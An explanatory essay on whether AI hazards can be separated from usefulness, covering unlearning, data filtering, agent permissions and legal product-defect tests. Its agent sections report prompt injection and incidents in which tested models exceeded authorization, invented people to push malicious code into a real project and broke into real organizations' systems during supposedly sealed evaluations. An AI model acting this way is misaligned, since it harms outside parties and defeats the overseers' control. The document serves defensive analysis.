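*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) lists resistance to relearning among the things researchers should check. It cites several studies in which a little further training restored hazardous knowledge, sometimes even when the training text was harmless and unrelated to the hazard. The paper's explanation is that many unlearning methods mask an ability instead of eliminating it.

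Users can also undo a removal by accident. People often compress a model by storing each of its numbers in only 4 bits, so it runs on cheaper machines. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under this kind of compression.

Evaluators should therefore measure the hazard score again after making the modifications that people are likely to try. In the four-option example, suppose an afternoon of retraining raises the hazard score from 35 percent back up to 55 percent. The model then scores 30 points above guessing, compared with 35 originally, so the lasting reduction in hazard is 14 percent rather than 71 percent.

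If someone can restore a removed ability with little effort, that counts against the removal, but how little is partly a matter of judgment. One sensible comparison is the effort needed to teach the same ability to a similar model that never had it. If restoring the ability takes just as much effort, the removal is about as durable as it can be, but if it takes a hundredth as much, most of the ability was probably still there.

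*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that even after information has been completely removed from a model, users can supply new information in their prompts, without changing the weights. Barez and colleagues add that a model might rebuild a lost ability from its remaining knowledge, for example by combining basic programming concepts to figure out how to break into a computer. A hazard that consists of a few rare facts is more likely to stay removed than one that a capable model can work out from common knowledge.

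### Dual use, refusal and low risk

A system is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends, but the two uses may depend on different abilities. For example, a model might be able to tutor a biology student and also advise someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen, yet the two tasks may depend on largely different facts. Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of a model's training, relies on such differences. Beneficial and harmful cyber skills are harder to separate, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

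Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can prevent a good deal of harm, but the model may still be able to answer them, much as a tank in a chemical plant stays full when its valve is closed. If researchers test a model with hazardous questions and it refuses to answer, it scores zero, and the formula then gives the share of hazard removed as 100 percent. To get a meaningful score, they first have to get past the refusals, for instance by training a copy of the model to answer.

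This matters less when the hazard is a tendency to behave in a certain way. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate problems, because models represent them differently, and concludes that alignment (training that shapes a model's behavior) can reduce toxic language. If a customer service model stops insulting people, most of that hazard is gone, even if the model still knows the insults.

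A low risk doesn't make a hazard separable either. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, using multiplication signs only to show that the factors interact. In their example of a chemical plant, a company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. A remote plant may never hurt anyone and still need a lethal gas to make its product.

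A 71 percent drop in a hazard score doesn't mean 71 percent less harm. If a dangerous task has ten steps and a model can no longer explain seven of them, that may stop a beginner but only slow down a trained chemist. These percentages are useful for comparing changes to the same system, but forecasting harm also requires knowing who is likely to misuse it and what other resources they have.

### Inherent danger in product liability law

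For decades, American courts have had to distinguish avoidable dangers from unavoidable ones to decide when a manufacturer should pay for an injury. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints the main texts on this distinction, which come from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American law. Under the 1965 version, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. The fusel oil is an impurity hazard, like the dioxin in 2,4,5-T, while the alcohol is a product hazard.

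An Ohio statute, *Product defective in design or formulation* (section 2307.75 of the Ohio Revised Code), uses a similar idea. Under division (E), a design is not defective if the harm came from an inherent characteristic that ordinary people recognize and that "cannot be eliminated without substantially compromising the product's usefulness or desirability". Division (F) protects a manufacturer if, when the product left its control, no practical and technically feasible alternative was available that would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's usefulness.

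In 1998 the Ohio Supreme Court, in *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword, Inc.*, had to decide whether a disposable lighter that worked properly could still have a defective design. The defendants argued that a lighter is supposed to make a flame. The court agreed that no design could eliminate the flame, but said the complaint was about how easily a child could light one, which a child-resistant design might change. The court quoted an estimate that children under five playing with lighters caused about 5,800 house fires and 170 deaths a year.

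The court decided only that a jury could weigh the lighter's risks against its benefits, not that the lighter was defective. But its reasoning helps with AI as well, because it shows that whether a hazard can be separated from usefulness depends on how the hazard is described. A lawn mower must have rotating blades, but it doesn't have to let the operator's foot slide under them. Similarly, if the hazard of an AI agent is described as its capability, removing the hazard would make the agent less useful, but there may be a narrower danger that the developer could remove.

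In an earlier case that the court discussed, a murder victim's family sued the maker of a cheap handgun. They argued that the gun's risks outweighed its benefits but did not propose a safer design, and they lost.

This point is central to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, from 1997, under which a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft the rule, explain its origins and note that it applies in most but not all cases. Courts have generally left legislatures and agencies to decide whether whole categories of dangerous products, such as alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools, should be sold at all. The EPA's decisions on carbofuran and aldicarb were of this kind.

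The legal test is close to the one used here but broader, because it also gives manufacturers a reason to add guards. A child-resistant lighter can still start a house fire, so in engineering terms the hazard remains. By the same reasoning, a well-designed refusal could count as a reasonable alternative design without removing anything from the model. Ohio's statute also sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" loss of usefulness. A 2 percent loss presumably falls below it and a 40 percent loss presumably exceeds it, but judges and juries have to settle the cases in between.

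The statute lists foreseeable modifications and alterations among the factors in judging a product's risks, which is similar to the durability question. It makes an exception for prescription drugs, which do not count as defective for being unavoidably unsafe in some respect, as long as the manufacturer gives adequate warning.

### A toxicity score that works in both directions

Drug research also provides an extreme case of an ability whose hazard is hard to separate from its usefulness. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment by Urbina and colleagues with software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The software proposes molecules and penalizes those it predicts will be toxic. The researchers said the misuse of such tools had never occurred to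 them until an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about it.

To prepare for the talk, the researchers reversed one function so that the software rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, it had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including a nerve agent. They did not make any of them, and turning a prediction into a weapon would take much more work. But they warned that many companies synthesize chemicals to order and that few checks would stop someone from having a toxic one made.

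It is hard to see what the company could have removed from this software, because the dangerous part, the toxicity prediction, was a safety feature. Without it, the software could no longer be reversed in this way, but it would also stop steering chemists away from molecules that might poison patients. Making the prediction less accurate would not help either. Chemists and poisoners would use the same ranking of molecules by toxicity, starting from opposite ends, so any error that misled a poisoner could also mislead a chemist.

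A developer might be able to separate a little of the hazard by capping the toxicity score. A chemist looking for a medicine can discard every molecule above a fairly low level of toxicity without knowing which is the deadliest. Capped software would still identify poisons but would not rank the worst of them. The cap would be harder to remove if the developer applied it to the training data, since anyone with the code could delete a cap on the output. Even then, someone with uncapped data could undo it by training the model further.

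The researchers recommended controlling access. Developers could keep a model on their own computers, let the public use it through an interface, and share the code and data only on request. Users could not then reverse the function themselves. The amount of protection depends on what the interface returns. If it shows only molecules that passed the toxicity check, a user learns little about the others. If it returns a toxicity score for any submitted molecule, a patient user can submit many and keep the ones with the highest scores.

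## Tools, networks and credentials that the task does not need

The toxicity prediction was built into the drug company's software, and removing it would have made the software worse. But an agent's permission to send email lies outside the model, and whoever granted it can withdraw it in minutes, without losing anything useful if the agent's job never involved sending email. Among the hazards of AI, this unneeded access comes closest to a pure process hazard like the stock of MIC at Institute.

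### How an agent gets its access

To give an agent access to email, somebody installs a tool with functions such as "read message" and "send message", and the model receives a description of them. The tool also needs a credential, such as a password or a digital token, which the mail server checks before it carries out a request. A setting determines whether the tool acts on the model's requests at once or waits for a person to approve them. If the agent can run code, that code can also use any network connection or credential it finds on the machine.

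Agents often end up with more access than they need because tools combine several functions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, gives the example of a developer who needs an assistant only to read email but picks a plugin that can also send it.

A simple mistake can then cause harm. An agent that could log in to its user's computer once changed the system so badly that the machine became unusable.

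A model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it doesn't reliably keep the two apart. An attacker can therefore write instructions into an email or a web page, and a model that reads them may follow them. This is called prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as an unsolved weakness of all large language models.

Even without an attacker, an agent may go beyond its instructions because an unauthorized step would help it finish the task. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that had to solve a puzzle on a simulated network in July 2026. One of them tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to argue for accepting it.

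Mistakes, prompt injection and overreach would each need a different remedy inside the model, but they all cause harm through the agent's permissions. If an assistant can't send email, its designer doesn't have to predict whether it would send one by mistake, on an attacker's orders or on its own initiative.

### An assistant that summarizes email

Suppose a firm wants an assistant to give each employee a morning summary of new email. The software it buys can read, send and delete messages, browse the web, and pay bills with a company card.

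| Permission | Does the summary need it? | What the assistant can no longer do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | (the firm keeps this permission) |
| Send | No | Forward private email to an outsider, or write to anyone in the employee's name |
| Delete | No | Lose messages, or hide a warning by erasing it |
| Browse | No | Pick up hostile text from web pages, or pass private text to an outside site |
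| Pay | No | Pay a false invoice |

Removing the last four permissions leaves some hazards in place. The summary may omit an important message or give the wrong deadline. A hostile email can still distort the summary. For instance, it might make the assistant report that a supplier has new bank details, and an employee may then pay the wrong account. The assistant still handles private email, so the firm has to trust whoever runs the model. Private text could also leak if the program that displays the summary loads web content automatically.

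The firm can also narrow the read permission. A morning summary needs the new messages but probably not ten years of old ones, and giving the assistant access to fewer messages limits the worst case, just as storing less of a dangerous chemical does in a plant. This has a drawback, since Meta notes that an email agent may use older messages for context. The assistant still needs the new messages, which contain both private information and any hostile text, so that part of the danger is a product hazard.

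Removing the other permissions does very well on the three questions in the previous section. It eliminates the harms that require them, and the people who read the summaries lose nothing. Retraining the model cannot restore the permissions, because they were never in its weights, and a hostile email cannot grant them. But the firm can restore them with a few clicks, and it probably will as soon as somebody asks the assistant to answer messages too.

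### Least privilege and excessive agency

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. Computer security specialists followed it long before anyone built AI agents. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" when an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should.

OWASP suggests three remedies for the email assistant. The developer can choose a plugin that only reads email, give it a read-only credential, or make the user review each message and press "send".

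Limiting what the credential allows is usually a firmer protection than limiting the plugin. An agent that can run code and finds a credential that allows sending may be able to send email without the plugin, but the server would refuse if the credential were read-only. Having the user press "send" is what engineers call a procedural safeguard, because the assistant can still prepare a harmful message and a busy person may approve it unread.

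OWASP separately lists measures that don't prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. OWASP's *LLM08*, the entry in an earlier edition, gives the example of limiting how fast the assistant can send messages. That would stop it from sending spam to thousands of people, but not from leaking a secret in a single message.

Excessive agency rose on OWASP's list from eighth place in that edition to sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. Akamai, an internet security company, links the latest rise to the growing use of agents that retrieve data and carry out business tasks.

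### Meta's Rule of Two

Least privilege removes access that a task doesn't need, but some tasks need a dangerous combination of permissions. To answer the employee's email, the assistant has to read text from strangers, see private messages and send replies. An attacker who gets an instruction into the inbox could then make the assistant forward the private messages.

Meta's rule is meant for such cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

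- It processes input that may be hostile.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. To steal data this way, an attacker has to get hostile text into the agent, reach private data and send that data out, so blocking any one of these steps stops the attack. The summarizing assistant satisfies the rule because it can't send anything.

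Meta describes several ways to restrict an assistant that answers email. It can process messages only from trusted senders, which would be little use to a shop whose customers are strangers. It can work without private data, for instance in a test environment, but then it can't manage a real inbox. Or it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, though checking takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

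An agent's permissions can also change partway through a job. The agent might research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems.

Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically", so the protection doesn't depend on whether the model spots an attack. This is convincing where the designer has removed one of the three properties, but less so where the designer relies instead on a list of trusted senders or an approval button. An attacker may take over a trusted sender's account, and Meta warns that users may confirm blindly. Meta supports the rule with reasoning and hypothetical examples, but gives no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how many tasks agents can no longer complete.

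Meta says that satisfying the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent with a live internet connection but no private data complies with the rule, and in 2026 such agents broke into real companies' systems.

### Live internet in tests meant to be sealed

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find hidden information, the "flag", on a simulated network. To measure the model's full ability, developers often switch off the safeguards that would block such behavior in a released model. The test environment then has to keep the model away from real targets. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used environments from an outside company, Irregular.

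In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error in Irregular's environment had left the machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

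In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, harmful code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

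Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. It later said that the models had acted recklessly, and that their reasoning was biased toward this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. On either explanation, the models needed a connection to real systems to do harm, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

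Training models to behave better has not yet given the same assurance. In a simulated test that copied parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behavior on the real internet.

OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, which was supposed to be isolated. The next day Meta confirmed a case of its own but did not name the organization that its model had attacked. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse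 Spark 1.1 and asked how Meta decides to authorize weaker guardrails during tests.

Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that the model stopped in all three instances. Irregular had told the companies in late July, but the public learned of the cases separately, as Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

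The number of separate failures is still unclear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular's account did not give a total number of incidents.

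### Did the tests need the internet?

Anthropic and OpenAI say the tests were meant to run without internet access, and Irregular says it provided that access unintentionally. On that view, the connection was a pure process hazard. But Irregular also argues that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet.

A source told Axios that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests, which typically had internet access. Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding with its partner. The two sides may therefore never have clearly decided whether the tests needed internet access, and without that decision nobody could apply least privilege. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers.

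Irregular disabled the affected test, and Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Adkins said her team had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under the rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model. Evaluators should verify this before every test, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

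### Absent, blocked or forbidden

Access is absent when the AI system has no connection or lacks a credential that would allow the action. It is blocked when the connection exists but a barrier, such as a firewall or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), prevents the system from using it.

A barrier can fail because someone sets it up wrongly or because an agent defeats it. In Irregular's tests, internet access was open, whereas in the Hugging Face incident the models got past a barrier. OpenAI says it disabled internet access for some tasks at the time but let models reach a service for installing software packages.

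Telling a model not to use the internet is weaker than removing or blocking access, because it depends on the model to obey. The prompts in Anthropic's tests wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not forbid using it. The false statement may have encouraged the models to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

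Designers can rarely remove all access. Even Anthropic's sealed environment needs a connection to the model, and a sandbox usually runs on a machine that other software uses. A designer may therefore be able to remove one kind of access, such as a credential for making payments, but only block another.

Anthropic wants evaluators to test a sandbox by telling the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Humans should supervise the test closely, ideally with the sandbox inside a second one. A payment credential that nobody issued doesn't need such a test, but someone still has to confirm that it doesn't exist, since Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about the internet connection.

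### When the job needs the shell or the web

The UK institute had given its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond what the institute had authorized and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

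The agents used this access to get their tools, so it wasn't clearly unnecessary. But downloading a tool doesn't require the ability to open accounts or write to strangers. If each kind of access is considered separately, some of it was still a process hazard. The institute is now building finer network controls, and its staff must justify giving an agent internet access instead of treating it as the default.

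A coding agent is a harder case because it needs a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. The agent uses the shell to run tests and change files, but the same shell can delete those files. A shell would be purely a process hazard in an assistant that only summarizes email, which doesn't need one. In a coding agent it is part of the product, because without it the agent could suggest changes but not test them.

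The designer can still limit what the shell can reach. The agent can work on a copy of the code, so that a mistake ruins only the copy. It can work without passwords for the systems that customers use, and without a network connection if the packages it needs are already installed. These limits interfere little with fixing a fault in one program, but they interfere more with finding out why a live website keeps crashing.

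Meta's examples show how designers can keep a permission an agent needs and remove something else. Its hypothetical research agent needs the open web, so it uses a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts and has little private information beyond the request. Its coding agent may not need the web, but it does need some of the company's live systems, so Meta filters what it reads by author to keep out untrusted text.

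Even a well-chosen permission allows actions that nobody wants. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) observes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. An assistant that answers customers needs permission to send email, but it can use that permission to promise a refund the company never approved. Removing the permission would end the service, so the company has to rely on safeguards, such as having a person approve any message that mentions money.

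Least privilege also requires somebody to know the task in advance. That works for a morning summary, but many companies want a general assistant for whatever comes up, and its autonomy is part of what they pay for. Meta concedes that its rule will be hard to apply to some sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background. One option is to grant permissions for each task and revoke them afterwards, so that an assistant can pay one invoice without keeping access to the company card. Somebody still has to decide what each task requires, and an employee who gets forty approval requests a day will probably stop reading them.

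## Dangerous knowledge: what can be left out of training

An assistant's knowledge of viruses is stored in the model's weights, so a firm can't revoke it as it can a company card. But before training starts, the developer can leave out text that teaches how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Such text is a small part of the training data, and most people never ask a general-purpose model about the subject. A model trained without that text may still write letters, fix code and explain photosynthesis just as well.

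For most users, this knowledge resembles an impurity hazard, like the dioxin in 2,4,5-T, but it is a product hazard for a vaccine researcher who needs it. How much usefulness the model loses depends largely on how narrowly a developer can choose what to leave out of training.

### How a developer filters training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of data filtering. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Their procedure had five steps.

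1. They chose a topic. To be able to publish their work, they used biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. An earlier project had collected 24,453 scientific papers on such subjects, and 66,360 on general biology for comparison.
2. They sorted the documents. A language model picked out technical terms from the first set of papers. Software then let through any training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 percent of them. A classifier, here a small model trained to tell the two kinds of document apart, could review the rest.
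3. They dropped the documents that failed and made up the difference, partly with scientific documents that the classifier had approved, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.
4. They trained models from scratch on the filtered text, and one on the unfiltered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, another word for weights, and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
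5. They tested every model on both the hazardous subject and general knowledge.

Even the version of the filter that used the most computing added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. Sorting documents accurately is harder. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter from this study caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous, so the developer lost more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

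A classifier can also do badly in use after doing well in trials. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier on these was a large model following written instructions. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones.

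### What the filtered models lost

To measure the hazard, O'Brien and colleagues started from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions released in 2024 as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. But a test-taker who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

The team therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. For the second, they gave the model each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare the options, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. They measured general knowledge with several tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

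| Filter | Hazard, four options shown | Hazard, one answer at a time | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords throughout ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, then also the classifier in the last stage of training ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With 25 points again subtracted for guessing, the weak filter removed 50 percent of the measured hazard on the first test and 84 percent on the second, and it lowered the MMLU score by 0.5 percent. The strong filter removed only 42 percent of the hazard on the first test but all of it on the second, and it lowered the MMLU score by almost 9 percent.

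Small differences in the table may mean little. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the model with the weak filter scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 47 percent. Removing papers about pathogens should not improve a model's score on this test, so chance or the changed mix of text probably affects the other scores too. The large drop in the hazard scores is more convincing, particularly since it occurred with all four combinations of filters that the team tried.

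Anthropic's experiment gave a weaker result. Filtering lowered the hazard score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The questions again had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The unfiltered model was therefore not far above guessing to begin with, and filtering removed a third of that margin. The researchers found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology, or on tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. More aggressive filtering lowered scores mainly in chemistry and biology.

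### Why not remove the knowledge afterwards?

Unlearning would be more convenient, because a developer could apply it to a finished model instead of training a new one. RMU, an unlearning method released with WMDP, trains the model further so that hazardous text produces nearly random activity inside it, while its response to other text changes as little as possible. RMU can greatly lower a model's hazard score, and later researchers have used it mainly as a baseline that new methods try to outperform.

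Its weakness is poor durability. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English Wikipedia, removed biology in several ways, then measured how much biology text each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well needed 92 million.

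O'Brien and colleagues attacked their larger models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, another method applied after training, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The circuit-broken model lost its protection quickly, even when the new training text was Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The same Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores.

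Filtering does about as well as any method can by the standard of durability suggested earlier, because a filtered model never had the ability, apart from whatever the filter missed.

This doesn't make it secure against a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run many more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since producing the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000. But the papers came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so an attacker would mostly need the expertise to choose the right ones.

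### Medicine without biology, biology without medicine

An article about indoor farming may include one sentence on salmonella. If a developer wants to remove medical content from the training data, a filter that sorts whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests filtering individual tokens instead. In one version, the model reads the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. The classifier that identifies medical tokens had to consider the words on both sides, because "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program.

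The researchers chose medical knowledge as the target for removal because they could not afford to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities. They tried to keep knowledge of biology. After token filtering, their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The models got slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did.

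Rathi and Radford gave the blank-marker version and the unfiltered model the same training to refuse medical questions. The blank-marker version refused about twice as many medical questions, without refusing more ordinary questions. Despite its lack of medical knowledge, it could apparently tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But models trained on filtered data were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who removed several subjects could not easily teach the model to treat them differently.

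The Wikipedia experiment shows how a cruder filter spreads the loss. Dropping only the biology articles also made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. Dropping the articles on those three subjects too removed more biology knowledge, because they contain some biology, but it hurt the three subjects more. Under both filters, knowledge of culture, geography and history improved slightly, because the model spent more of its training on them.

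These findings agree with those of Wybitul and colleagues, who used unlearning to remove biology knowledge and found that performance suffered in the most closely related subjects. A developer who removes a few virology topics can probably keep the model just as useful to lawyers and programmers, but it will be less useful to some biologists.

### Knowledge in a removable part

Shilov and colleagues also tried to concentrate a model's knowledge of biology in one place so that they could remove it later. They used a model with 254 million parameters and reserved a small part of it for biology, including 64 of the 4,096 units in every layer of one type. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved part could change. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved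 parameters to zero.

The resulting model knew less biology than either filtered model. In medicine, chemistry and earth science, it did better than the model trained without articles on those subjects, but worse than the one trained without only the biology articles. It needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the more heavily filtered model. But its general knowledge only matched that of a normal model trained with 5 or 6 percent less computing.

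The method's main attraction is that it still works when some text is sorted wrongly. In a separate experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they cut out the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changes that part too.

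Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language, which stood in for specialized code. During training, text on virology always changed the virology module but changed the shared part of the model only half the time.

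Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering would have, and general performance stayed close to normal. The removal also withstood an attempt to restore the subject by further training, while removal by an unlearning method did not. But that attempt used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, so it is weak evidence that the removal would withstand a well-equipped attacker.

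Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never do so. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help somebody carry out a task.

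### Would it work in the largest models?

All of these models are much smaller than the ones companies sell, but the two studies that covered the widest range of model sizes suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's study, an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the computing used by their largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and about one thirtieth of that used by their largest document-filtered model. The gap was smaller in smaller models under both methods. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend for virology in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

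But these figures compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10,000 times as much computing as a small one, and filtering leaves the large model knowing only as much virology as an unfiltered model trained with a thousandth of its computing. That is still as much virology as an unfiltered model would know if trained with ten times the small model's computing. Whether that is dangerous depends on what such a model can do, which the relative figures don't measure.

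Missed documents may also matter more as models grow. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a handful of papers that slipped past the filter might be enough to teach them the dangerous material. Shilov and colleagues point to research on deliberately planted text, in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents behave the same way, the classifier has to become more accurate as the training data grow. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic, because they found that even a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text, though this also removed some harmless material.

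Relearning also got easier as models grew. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, larger filtered models needed less medical text to catch up, as a proportion of their original training, though resistance to relearning fell faster with size in the unlearned models.

A very capable model might also work out what the filter removed, a worry that Barez and colleagues raised about unlearning. Standard virology, chemistry and laboratory technique remain in the training data because too many people need them. None of these experiments tests whether a model could combine them to recover the missing knowledge, because the models used reason poorly.

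The large AI companies are in the best position to find out what can be left out of training. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model it released for download. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training. Outsiders can learn little from a company's statement that it filtered its data unless the company also publishes how much it removed and what the model could still do.

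### Handing the model what it never learned

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from summaries of the hazardous papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that they performed nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

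An agent with a search tool could find such papers by itself. The researchers reply that someone who can give a model the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more persuasive for a single fact than for a long project, in which a model might explain fifty papers, identify a contradiction between two of them and suggest what to try next. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defenses worked against an attacker who combined further training with supplied text.

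The same weakness could help legitimate researchers. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could connect it to a restricted library of papers when a vetted user, such as a vaccine laboratory, logs in. With GRAM, the company could instead leave the virology module in place for such users. Both methods control access to the hazard without eliminating it, and the module can leak. Knowledge added through a library may also be less useful than knowledge from training, since even when given the answer, the filtered models did not quite match the unfiltered one.

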